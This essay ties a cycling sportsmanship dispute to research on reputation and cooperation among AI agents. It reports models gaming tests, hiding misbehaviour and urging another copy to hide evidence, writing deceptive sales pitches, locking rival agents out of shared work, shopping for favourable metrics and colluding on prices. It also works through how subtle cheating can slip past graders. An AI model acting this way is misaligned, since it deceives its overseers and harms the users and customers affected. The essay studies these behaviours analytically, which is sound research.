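Riders disagreed about what the rule required in July 2010. Andy Schleck led Alberto Contador by 31 seconds overall and was attacking him on the Port de Balès, a climb in the Pyrenees, when Schleck's chain came off. Contador rode past him, gained 39 seconds that day and took the overall lead. Spectators booed him when he received the yellow jersey. Two weeks earlier, the field had slowed down after Schleck crashed on a wet road in Belgium, so Schleck's supporters could argue that Contador knew the custom. Contador said he hadn't known about the chain when he accelerated. Others argued that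 a rider who has started an attack can't expect his rivals to stop when his own equipment fails.

Everyone could see what Contador did, but he had room for an excuse because they couldn't tell what he knew and had never agreed exactly which accidents the rule covered. He also had a chance of winning the Tour, with less than a week of racing left. He apologised in a video that night, which suggests that he cared what people thought of him, but he couldn't give the time back. He won the Tour by 39 seconds, exactly what he had gained that day. In 2012 a sports court took the title from him because a sample he gave two days after the climb contained a banned drug, and the title passed to Schleck.

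## Do AI agents cooperate when they can see each other's records?

Contador could claim that he hadn't known about Schleck's chain because nobody else could tell what he knew. In experiments with AI agents, researchers can show every agent an exact record of what the others did, then run the same agents again without that record.

Early experiments used small programs that learned by trial and error and judged each other by a rule the researchers had chosen. Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues published one in 2021, and Martin Smit and Fernando Santos published another in 2024 that used a rule called stern judging. Also in 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had language models play the donation game with copies of themselves. Each donor saw what the recipient had done in the previous round, along with some information about earlier partners. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*,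 object that this game had a known last round. Nobody can repay help given in the last round, so a self-interested agent won't give any. It then has no reason to help in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Records compared with other remedies

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared records with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they counted as two. They told every agent to maximise its own points.

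The agents played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other by one. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds.

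Tewolde and colleagues ran each game first with no remedy and then with each of five remedies. Three of the remedies used repeated rounds, and agents knew that each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. With repeated partners, the same agents played each other every round. With simple records, agents met changing partners and saw what each had done in its last three rounds. With deeper records, they also saw what the partners from those rounds had done before, and what those partners' own partners had done.

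The other two remedies enforce cooperation within the game. A mediator is a published plan that plays for any agent who hands over its move. For example, it might cooperate if both players hand over their moves and defect if only one does. If one player hands over its move, the other then gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by playing for itself. A contract adds payments between players. If each defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

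The scores below run from 0, the average payoff when everybody defects, to 1, the payoff when everybody cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the published payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Deeper records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not measured |
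| Simple records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Seeing each other's records helped agents cooperate a good deal in the trust game but not at all in the traveller's dilemma. It also helped little in the public goods game, where an agent can't withhold its contribution from one partner without also withholding it from the other. Someone who responds to a neighbour's overfishing by overfishing too has the same problem, because this also hurts the other people who fish there. A contract avoids this problem by fining only the player who defected.

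The last column shows Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of users switching to whichever models earned most. The more cooperative models died out when there was no remedy, but the population moved to almost complete cooperation with repeated partners, mediators or contracts. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that selection for higher payoffs makes these mechanisms work better. They didn't show this for records, because the calculation needs a fixed payoff for each match-up of models, and agents with changing partners don't have one.

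### Why records did worst

In theory, records can support full cooperation in all four games. An agent that defects on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 immediately. If its next three partners defect in response, it loses 1 each time, for an expected loss of 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) given the chance that the game ends first. So defecting on a cooperator leaves an agent worse off if everyone else follows the rule.

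But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the agents can't tell from the game which of the two to expect. The strongest version of the proof also assumes deeper records that go back to the beginning, so that agents can work out who had a good reason to defect. For the three-round records in the experiment, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, using a rule that agents cooperate only if every outcome they can see in their own record and their partner's is full cooperation. One defection also spoils the record of the agent that suffered it, so that agent's next partner defects too. The rule therefore works in a population that never defects, but a few persistent defectors can ruin cooperation.

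When they played with records, models other than the two versions of Gemini defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first moves in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Agents then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Many agents therefore started with a bad record and met partners that defected in return. The two versions of Gemini had the lowest average payoffs under both kinds of record, which suggests that opening generously may have lost them points.

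The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. This may not show that they prefer a blank record to a good one, because agents lack a record only in the first round. By later rounds, an agent may have met several defectors and become less willing to cooperate with anybody. A partner that cooperated last time may also have defected the time before. Still, if agents do treat a blank record better than a good one, an agent that can take a new name has a reason to do so.

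Some agents may also have mistaken justified defections for unjustified ones. If they disapproved of nearly all defection, as the models that Wei and colleagues tested did by default, an agent that punished a defector would have lost its good reputation. Deeper records showed whom an agent had defected against, which should have helped, but they didn't raise cooperation.

It is less clear that deeper records did harm. Average scores were lower with them than with simple records in all four games, but the difference was small in three, and the averages have wide margins of error. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, deeper records did slightly better than simple ones if they covered only two rounds, and also if the chance of another round was 90 per cent.

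In the same tests, the score in the prisoner's dilemma with simple records fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent. The theory doesn't explain this drop, because a longer future should make a good reputation worth more. Cooperation was also highest with the shortest history. The models may handle long histories badly, as Tewolde and colleagues suggest, but that wouldn't explain why a longer expected future reduced cooperation.

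Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into types. When agents could see each other's records, 58 per cent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions, and none mentioned returning good or bad treatment. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its move, but these explanations fit the agents' behaviour, in that the agents still had little idea what their partners would do next even though they knew what those partners had done before.

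### Adding gossip

Zhu and colleagues got much more cooperation from a system called ALIGN, in which agents play the donation game and never meet the same partner twice. After each round, the recipient writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Future donors can read all the messages before they decide whether to help. Zhu and colleagues told the agents to pursue their own long-term interest and said the game had no fixed end, though each agent was a donor only four times.

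| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the others as chat models. Whether the reasoning models cooperated depended more on whether they gained from it. In this game, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, so it can benefit the helper only if the helper gives the next round at least a fifth of the weight of the present one. o4-mini helped 98 per cent of the time when that weight was 0.99, 97 per cent when it was 0.5 and 1 per cent when it was 0.1. GPT-4o mini helped almost every time at all three weights,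 even at 0.1, where helping couldn't benefit it. Earlier researchers had found that reasoning makes models less cooperative. These results suggest instead that reasoning models withhold help when they have no selfish reason to give it.

Agents that receive gossip learn how others judge an act, which agents in *CoopEval* have to work out for themselves from the records. A donor that reads "others should be wary of this agent" knows both what happened and how the recipient expects others to react. To test whether the words mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents weren't told which digit meant "good". Even when they knew, several models cooperated less than with full messages.

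But ALIGN also made cooperation more rewarding. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by only 2. If agents look only at a partner's latest move, cooperating is worthwhile when it raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by at least 62.5 percentage points. In ALIGN's game, a rise of about 20 percentage points is enough. ALIGN also ran each population on a single model, whereas *CoopEval* mixed models with different opening moves. A fair test of gossip would add it to *CoopEval*'s games and mixed population, but neither study did this.

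ALIGN worked fairly well even when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the gossip with their own experience. However, an ordinary recipient in this game gains little by lying about a donor. Recipients weren't competing for a prize, unlike the workers in the envelope experiment, who marked down their rivals.

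### Letting agents choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests RepuNet, a system in which agents decide whom to deal with. Each agent describes its partners in words and scores them from −1 to 1. It can then keep or end each connection, and it can pass on gossip. In the main experiments, twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and decided whether to keep their promises to investors.

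| Share cooperating in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, cooperators formed tight groups over time and cut off defectors, so a defector could run out of willing partners. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, a defector got a new partner every round.

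Gossip made little difference in RepuNet, probably because agents could return to partners they already knew. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from direct reciprocity, which also did better than records in *CoopEval*. Ren and colleagues also made some agents prosocial from the start, which gave the others partners worth staying connected to. Their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which kept helping in ALIGN even when it had nothing to gain. The model doesn't cooperate in all circumstances, since cooperation collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the whole system, but more calculating models might respond less strongly to such a system.

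### Agents that learn what a good name means

The language models in ALIGN and RepuNet had already learned words such as "generous" and "selfish" in training. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents can develop a reputation system without that knowledge. Its method, COOPER, replaces language models with small programs that learn from rewards. Each program gives every other agent a number between −1 and 1 and shares these numbers with its neighbours. The numbers have no meaning at first, so each program has to learn both how to set them and how to act on them.

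Groups of ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate in the donation game, while ordinary learning agents without reputations ended up defecting. The improvement was only moderate in a more complicated game, in which agents move around a grid and collect coins. Training penalises COOPER agents for ratings that differ from their neighbours' average, so Song and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say the agents learn entirely from the game's rewards. The penalty pushes the agents towards a common view, which the agents in *CoopEval* had to reach on their own.

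When every agent was connected to every other, the norms that emerged were close to the reverse of the leading eight. Agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after both had defected. So a high rate of cooperation in such a group doesn't show that its members reward good conduct.

Song and colleagues also put one COOPER agent among agents that defected unless their partner's rating was above 0.5. Each cooperative act raised a rating by 0.25, so, leaving gossip aside, the COOPER agent had to cooperate three times with a partner before that partner would cooperate in return. It learned to do this, and its good reputation then led to cooperation among the others. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with agents that always cooperated, because they never retaliated, but it didn't exploit them fully, apparently because other agents would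 have heard about it.

LR2, a method that Tianyu Ren and colleagues published in 2025, instead builds reputation into the reward by multiplying an agent's payoff by a number that rises with its reputation. In the version that Song and colleagues tested, this number is 1 for an agent with a perfect reputation, 0.5 for one with a neutral reputation and 0 for one with the worst. Song and colleagues point out that this backfires when a cooperator meets a defector. If the cooperator loses 1 by helping, its reward falls by the full 1 if it has a perfect reputation, but doesn't fall at all if it has the worst. The model of Feng and colleagues, which multiplied payoff by reputation, had the same fault.

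Multiplication also increases what an agent with a good reputation gains from being helped, so the fault doesn't necessarily outweigh the benefit. LR2 produced some cooperation, though less than COOPER, in a test where helpers gave up only a fifth of what recipients gained. Song and colleagues used this easy version because LR2 struggled with harder ones. In the condition for restraint, LR2's designer sets part of ΔV by hand, whereas COOPER's agents have to learn the value of a good reputation from how others treat them.

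### Agents that can see who is doing well

In the studies above, an agent's reputation depends mostly on what it did. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents can also see how well others are doing. They harvest a shared resource, such as fish, which grows back fastest when the stock is at half its maximum. An agent that runs out of wealth starves. Nobody tells the agents how their harvest affects their later payoffs, so they have to learn this from experience.

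Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple programs that copy one another. Each agent compares itself with a randomly chosen peer, and the more the peer has earned, the more likely the agent is to copy it. As at the fish auction, this copying can spread overfishing. But each agent may also inspect one other agent per round and give up some of its own earnings to fine an agent that took more than the group's limit. These fines can change which agents earn the most and are therefore more likely to be copied.

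Suppose ten agents each inspect one peer and punish half the violators they find. A lone violator then has a 40 per cent chance of being fined. If the violator takes two extra crates, the fine must exceed five crates for restraint to look more profitable. Inspectors also lose some of their own payoff with each fine they impose, so agents that inspect less can look more successful, and others can copy them. In their simulation, Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment in the fifteenth round, and cooperation then faded.

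Each language-model agent read a short account of what a few peers had done and how they had fared, then chose its own harvest and whom to punish, rather than directly copying a successful peer's strategy. The agents also proposed rules in plain words and voted on one, which everybody saw in the next round.

Gupta and colleagues started groups of agents with either altruistic or selfish strategies, and with either plentiful or scarce resources. They report consistent differences in how well the models sustained cooperation and formed norms, and conclude that social learning and punishment can lead to cooperation across different models. But an agent that reads about a rich neighbour may imitate it, punish it or propose a stricter limit. Gupta and colleagues also note that the norms that emerge depend partly on each model's built-in tendencies and the wording of its instructions. It is therefore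 hard to separate the effect of seeing who succeeded from the effects of punishment, voting and the model's earlier training.

### Do the results carry over to newer models?

The newest models in *CoopEval* date from late 2025, and most of those in ALIGN and RepuNet are older or smaller. By October 2026, developers had released considerably stronger models. These are unlikely to produce the same percentages, especially since small changes to the settings had large effects on the older models.

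The tendency to follow incentives may carry over better to newer models. When agents played once with no mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of *CoopEval*'s four games. The newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. But they cooperated readily under contracts and mediators, and the reasoning models in ALIGN cooperated when gossip made it worthwhile. Newer models therefore seem likely to also show restraint only when it benefits them.

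It is harder to predict how newer models would respond to records alone. Cooperating benefited an agent in *CoopEval* only if enough others followed the same norm, and an agent can't create a shared norm just by reasoning better. GPT-5.2 earned about as much under simple records as GPT-4o did. A population of strong models might settle on a norm more easily, particularly if they had similar training, but *CoopEval* didn't include one.

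These agents also had no reason to care about finishing ahead. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, and the agents' written reasoning almost never mentioned beating the other player. People in Becks and Milinski's experiment cooperated much less once they could earn a bonus for finishing ahead. None of the AI experiments described here offered such a bonus or gave the best reputation to the highest scorer, so their results on reputation apply to agents judged mainly by their conduct.

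## What does training for task success do to an AI system's restraint?

Developers train many language models on tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, long before the models interact with other agents. This training can teach a model to break rules even if nobody intends this and the model's reasoning never involves its reputation.

### How training turns a missed violation into a habit

Suppose a developer trains a language model to repair faulty computer programs. The model makes many attempts to repair each program, and the attempts differ because it generates text partly at random. An automatic grader runs tests on each attempt and gives it 1 point if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. The cycle repeats with new programs.

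The software adjusts the model for the whole attempt, including any reasoning before the answer, and has no information about why the tests passed. If the model repaired the program, it becomes more likely to repair the next one, but if it passed the tests without a repair and the grader missed this, it becomes more likely to do that again.

Suppose the model follows the rules in 990 of 1,000 attempts and passes the tests in 40 per cent of those. In the other 10 it exploits a flaw in the tests and passes 80 per cent of the time. The grader therefore rewards 396 honest attempts and 8 violations. Violations were 1 per cent of all attempts but 2 per cent of the rewarded ones, so a model that learns to imitate the rewarded attempts will break the rules about twice as often. If every round works the same way, it breaks them in 24 per cent of attempts after five rounds and 91 per cent after ten.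 Over those ten rounds the developer sees the pass rate climb from 40 to 76 per cent, although the model is no better at repairing programs.

Enough detection reverses this, as with the honour for the top boat, and here the grader would have to catch more than half of the violations. But some problems have no honest solution, for example because one of the tests contains a mistake. Every rewarded attempt at such a problem is a violation, so the model learns to cheat even if the grader catches 99 violations in 100. The developer can remove these problems, or give a caught violation a lower score than an honest failure.

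Training can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows at least occasionally. If the model never tries to fool the tests, training can't reward it for doing so. A habit that doesn't affect the result is equally common in successes and failures, so over many attempts training leaves it roughly unchanged.

None of this requires the model to want a good score or to weigh a gain today against its future standing as Marta does. Careless methods spread the same way among Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories. Determining whether a trained model also considers how others will judge it requires separate evidence.

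### Training to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

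A message was rewarded only if it beat another one. The readers couldn't see the original product description, biography or article, so they couldn't tell whether a claim was invented. El and Zou later had a different model, GPT-4o, compare new messages with the originals and flag any deception. The table shows the results for the second version of the training.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
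|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the untrained model didn't say what a watch case was made of, while the trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description didn't mention. In another, a trained model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The trained models also used more populist language in elections and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

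The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but the reward didn't depend on whether they did. If a model followed the instruction but lost the readers' vote, its message was discarded.

El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off between success and restraint look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures pair one model's gain with the other's misconduct.

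Some of the changes are also very small. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose by about four in 1,024, and its win rate barely increased. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama won more often on the same task while its disinformation fell, so a model doesn't always have to deceive to win.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, education and income instead of by a short biography. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average and populism by 19 per cent, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The kinds of misconduct that training encourages therefore seem to depend on the audience.

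Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over its pre-training pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. But these people never received the product, and a buyer who found no silicone in it might complain or warn others. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know things from outside the conversation, could penalise fabrications that simulated users accept.

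The experiment also lacks a comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages. Such a model would show how much of the rise in deception came from selecting winners and how much from further training of any kind.

### From fooling tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to break one rule in training can become more likely to break others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic told a model about ways to fool the tests in programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training. The model learned to fool the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developer's aims and trying to sabotage research.

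MacDiarmid and colleagues found that three changes helped. The first was to prevent the reward hacking itself. The second was to make safety training more varied, because training on ordinary conversations had improved the model's behaviour in conversation but not when it worked on tasks as an agent. The third, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited them, but the misconduct no longer spread to other behaviour. One explanation is that rewarding a model for something forbidden teaches it to break rules more generally, whereas rewarding it for something permitted doesn't.

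In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the study with four models that anyone can download, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They trained the models on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for setting out its reasoning in the right format.

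In one set of runs, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to use them under most training settings. As in El and Zou's experiment, obeying the instruction earned no points.

In another set of runs, the models had read about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, and the instructions didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to use the loopholes. Neither GPT-OSS model did, although both had learned to when the instructions described the loopholes. Before the reward training, models with this background very rarely used the loopholes unless the instructions prompted them to, so training can turn a handful of attempts into a habit, but it may not.

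Golechha and colleagues found that hacking spread to other misconduct less consistently than MacDiarmid and colleagues had found. When the instructions described the loopholes, models in the worst runs misbehaved in about 4 to 6 per cent of evaluations on average. The Olmo models that had read the documents averaged 6 to 13 per cent, largely because of one evaluation that gave them a chance to frame a colleague, which one model did 65 per cent of the time. But when the researchers combined the documents with the instructions, one GPT-OSS model misbehaved less after learning to hack.

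The documents also caused some of the misconduct. Two of the four models misbehaved more after reading them, before they had earned any reward for hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this effect in their model.

The institute's test of inoculation prompting was inconclusive. One Olmo model learned to hack under all six versions of the instructions, soonest under instructions to hack and latest under instructions not to. In two of the evaluations, misconduct was most frequent under instructions that permitted or encouraged hacking, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. But the rates were mostly low, so this is weak evidence that inoculation prompting fails. It does give developers a reason to test the method on each new model.

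### Three scores for one model

A grader that discovers a violation still has to decide how to score it, and this decision can affect the result more than anything else. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, faced this decision in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

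METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
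|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If METR counted cheating as success, Sol's estimated time horizon would be more than twenty times as long. A ranking of AI models by time horizon therefore depends partly on how METR scores cheating.

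METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheats as failures may make Sol look weaker than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. It may also make Sol look stronger, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The figure above 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

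METR's later results suggest that the measurement problem remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

A high ranking may help OpenAI attract customers, but Sol gains nothing from it. However, if developers use scores like these to decide which model to release or develop further, the scoring rule affects how later models behave. A developer who counts undetected cheating as success will tend to keep the models that are best at cheating undetected.

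### Do models take account of being watched?

METR also noted that Sol concealed misbehaviour and reasoned about METR's test environment. Incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A system that took its reputation into account would do such things. But training could also produce concealment in a system that doesn't consider its reputation, because attempts that hide a violation are more likely to earn the reward.

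Suppose that, in the program-repair example, 10 attempts in 1,000 cheat openly and another 10 cheat subtly. Either kind would pass 80 per cent of the time if undetected, but the grader catches 90 per cent of the open cheating and only 20 per cent of the subtle kind. Openly cheating attempts therefore keep their points 8 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for honest attempts and 64 per cent for subtly cheating ones. After two rounds of training, the number of cheating attempts per 1,000 has risen from 20 to 26, but the number the grader catches has fallen from 11 to about 5, so a developer relying on the grader would reasonably conclude that the model was becoming more honest.

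METR raises this worry about future models. It found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed Sol's misbehaviour, because the same monitoring might also reveal something worse. But if later models show fewer problems, they may simply have learned to evade the monitoring. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on what it writes in its reasoning, since punishing suspicious thoughts would give it a reason to hide them. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

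A better way to tell habit from calculation is to change what a model believes about who is watching. A model that breaks rules out of habit should keep doing so when it believes it is being watched, while one that considers its reputation should behave better. Golechha and colleagues tried this with an Olmo model that had learned to hack. Telling it that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well did. This suggests that the model took observers into account, but the researchers tested only two models, found small differences and are not confident in the result.

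They also found cases that point towards habit. In some runs, a model worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning, then submitted an answer that fooled the tests. It had been instructed to make its reasoning match its answer. The reasoning showed no sign that the model had weighed the risk of being caught, although it may have done so without writing it down.

Experiments provide good evidence that training for results can select for violation, but only suggestive evidence that the resulting models deliberately protect their standing. It is unclear how much of the misbehaviour outside experiments comes from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

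### Three agents with incompatible orders

An agent trained to finish its task may meet another agent that can finish only if the first one fails. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with such a conflict. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

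With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by locking the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, agents left written apologies, removed the harmful programs they had installed and asked for a human to step in.

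A good reputation was of little use to the agents after the run. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market "with no reputation to lose". ΔV in the condition for restraint was therefore close to zero beyond the four hours, yet nearly all the Mythos 5 agents eventually stopped fighting.

Direct reciprocity could explain part of this, because four hours is long enough for an agent to retaliate many times. Continued fighting could also have left the software unusable, and then no agent would have succeeded. Copies of one model also tend to reason alike, so a truce that appeals to one should appeal to the others. All three conditions held for the older models too, yet they rarely made peace, so something in the newer models must also have mattered, perhaps their training or their ability to work out what the others had been told to do. A mixture of models might settle less often than three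 copies of Mythos 5 did.

Greater ability alone doesn't seem to make agents more restrained. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out first, and only later reversed the lockouts and made peace. An agent that wins by force sooner leaves less time for anyone to propose a truce.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the software performed in each language and keep the best version. In one run, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". This is a fairly clear sign that the agent was considering how others would judge it, though only for the length of the run. The Rust agent won the comparison, and the others gave up their claims to the software.

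The losing agents showed restraint towards the winner by accepting a result they could have tried to overturn. They also abandoned what their own users had asked for. That may have been the best outcome available, since only one language could be used, but the agents chose it with a test that one of them had helped to design in its own favour. When agents asked a human to step in, someone outside the group could decide.

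### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Each user in that experiment at least had an agent working for them. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same goods, which cost them each 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Customers in such a market buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards 10.

Suppose four sellers with unit costs of 10 all charge 14 and split 100 customers evenly, so each earns 100. A seller that cut its price to 13.90 would take all the customers and earn 390, until the others matched it. Holding the price at 14 is restraint toward the other sellers, as in Green and Porter's cartel, but the customers together pay 400 more than they would at a price of 10.

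Anthropic's agents learned this kind of restraint quickly. When they could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, where no seller could hide a discount as the American railways had. Identical prices can also result from fierce competition, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 these were, so the case with private messages is clearer evidence of collusion. Anthropic also didn't measure what customers lost, but a minimum price above cost would make them pay more.

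Copies of one model don't always cooperate, even when they can communicate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could send messages, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Other agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

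Agents may also make sacrifices for a group whose aim is harmful. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. It found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

Cooperation among agents is poor evidence that they will show restraint towards anyone outside the group. A reputation system can even make them less restrained, because agents earn a good reputation by doing what the raters value. If only sellers rate one another, a seller that cuts its price gets a bad reputation, no matter how much its customers benefit.

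## Could a reputation system bind an AI agent that seeks only to complete its task?

Suppose a company rents out an AI agent that repairs software, and the agent aims only to complete as many repairs as possible. It gets one job a week for as long as clients trust it. It completes 60 per cent of its jobs if it follows clients' rules and 90 per cent if it breaks them, for example by using a password it found in a private file. Clients who learn of a violation never hire it again.

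If the agent gives each week 0.9 times the weight of the week before, following the rules is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6 completed jobs. A violation raises this week's chance of success by 0.3 but risks all later work, and that work is worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. So the agent does better by following the rules if clients discover at least 0.3/5.4 of violations, or about one in eighteen. This holds even if the agent doesn't care about honesty or its clients, because it needs good standing to get future jobs to complete.

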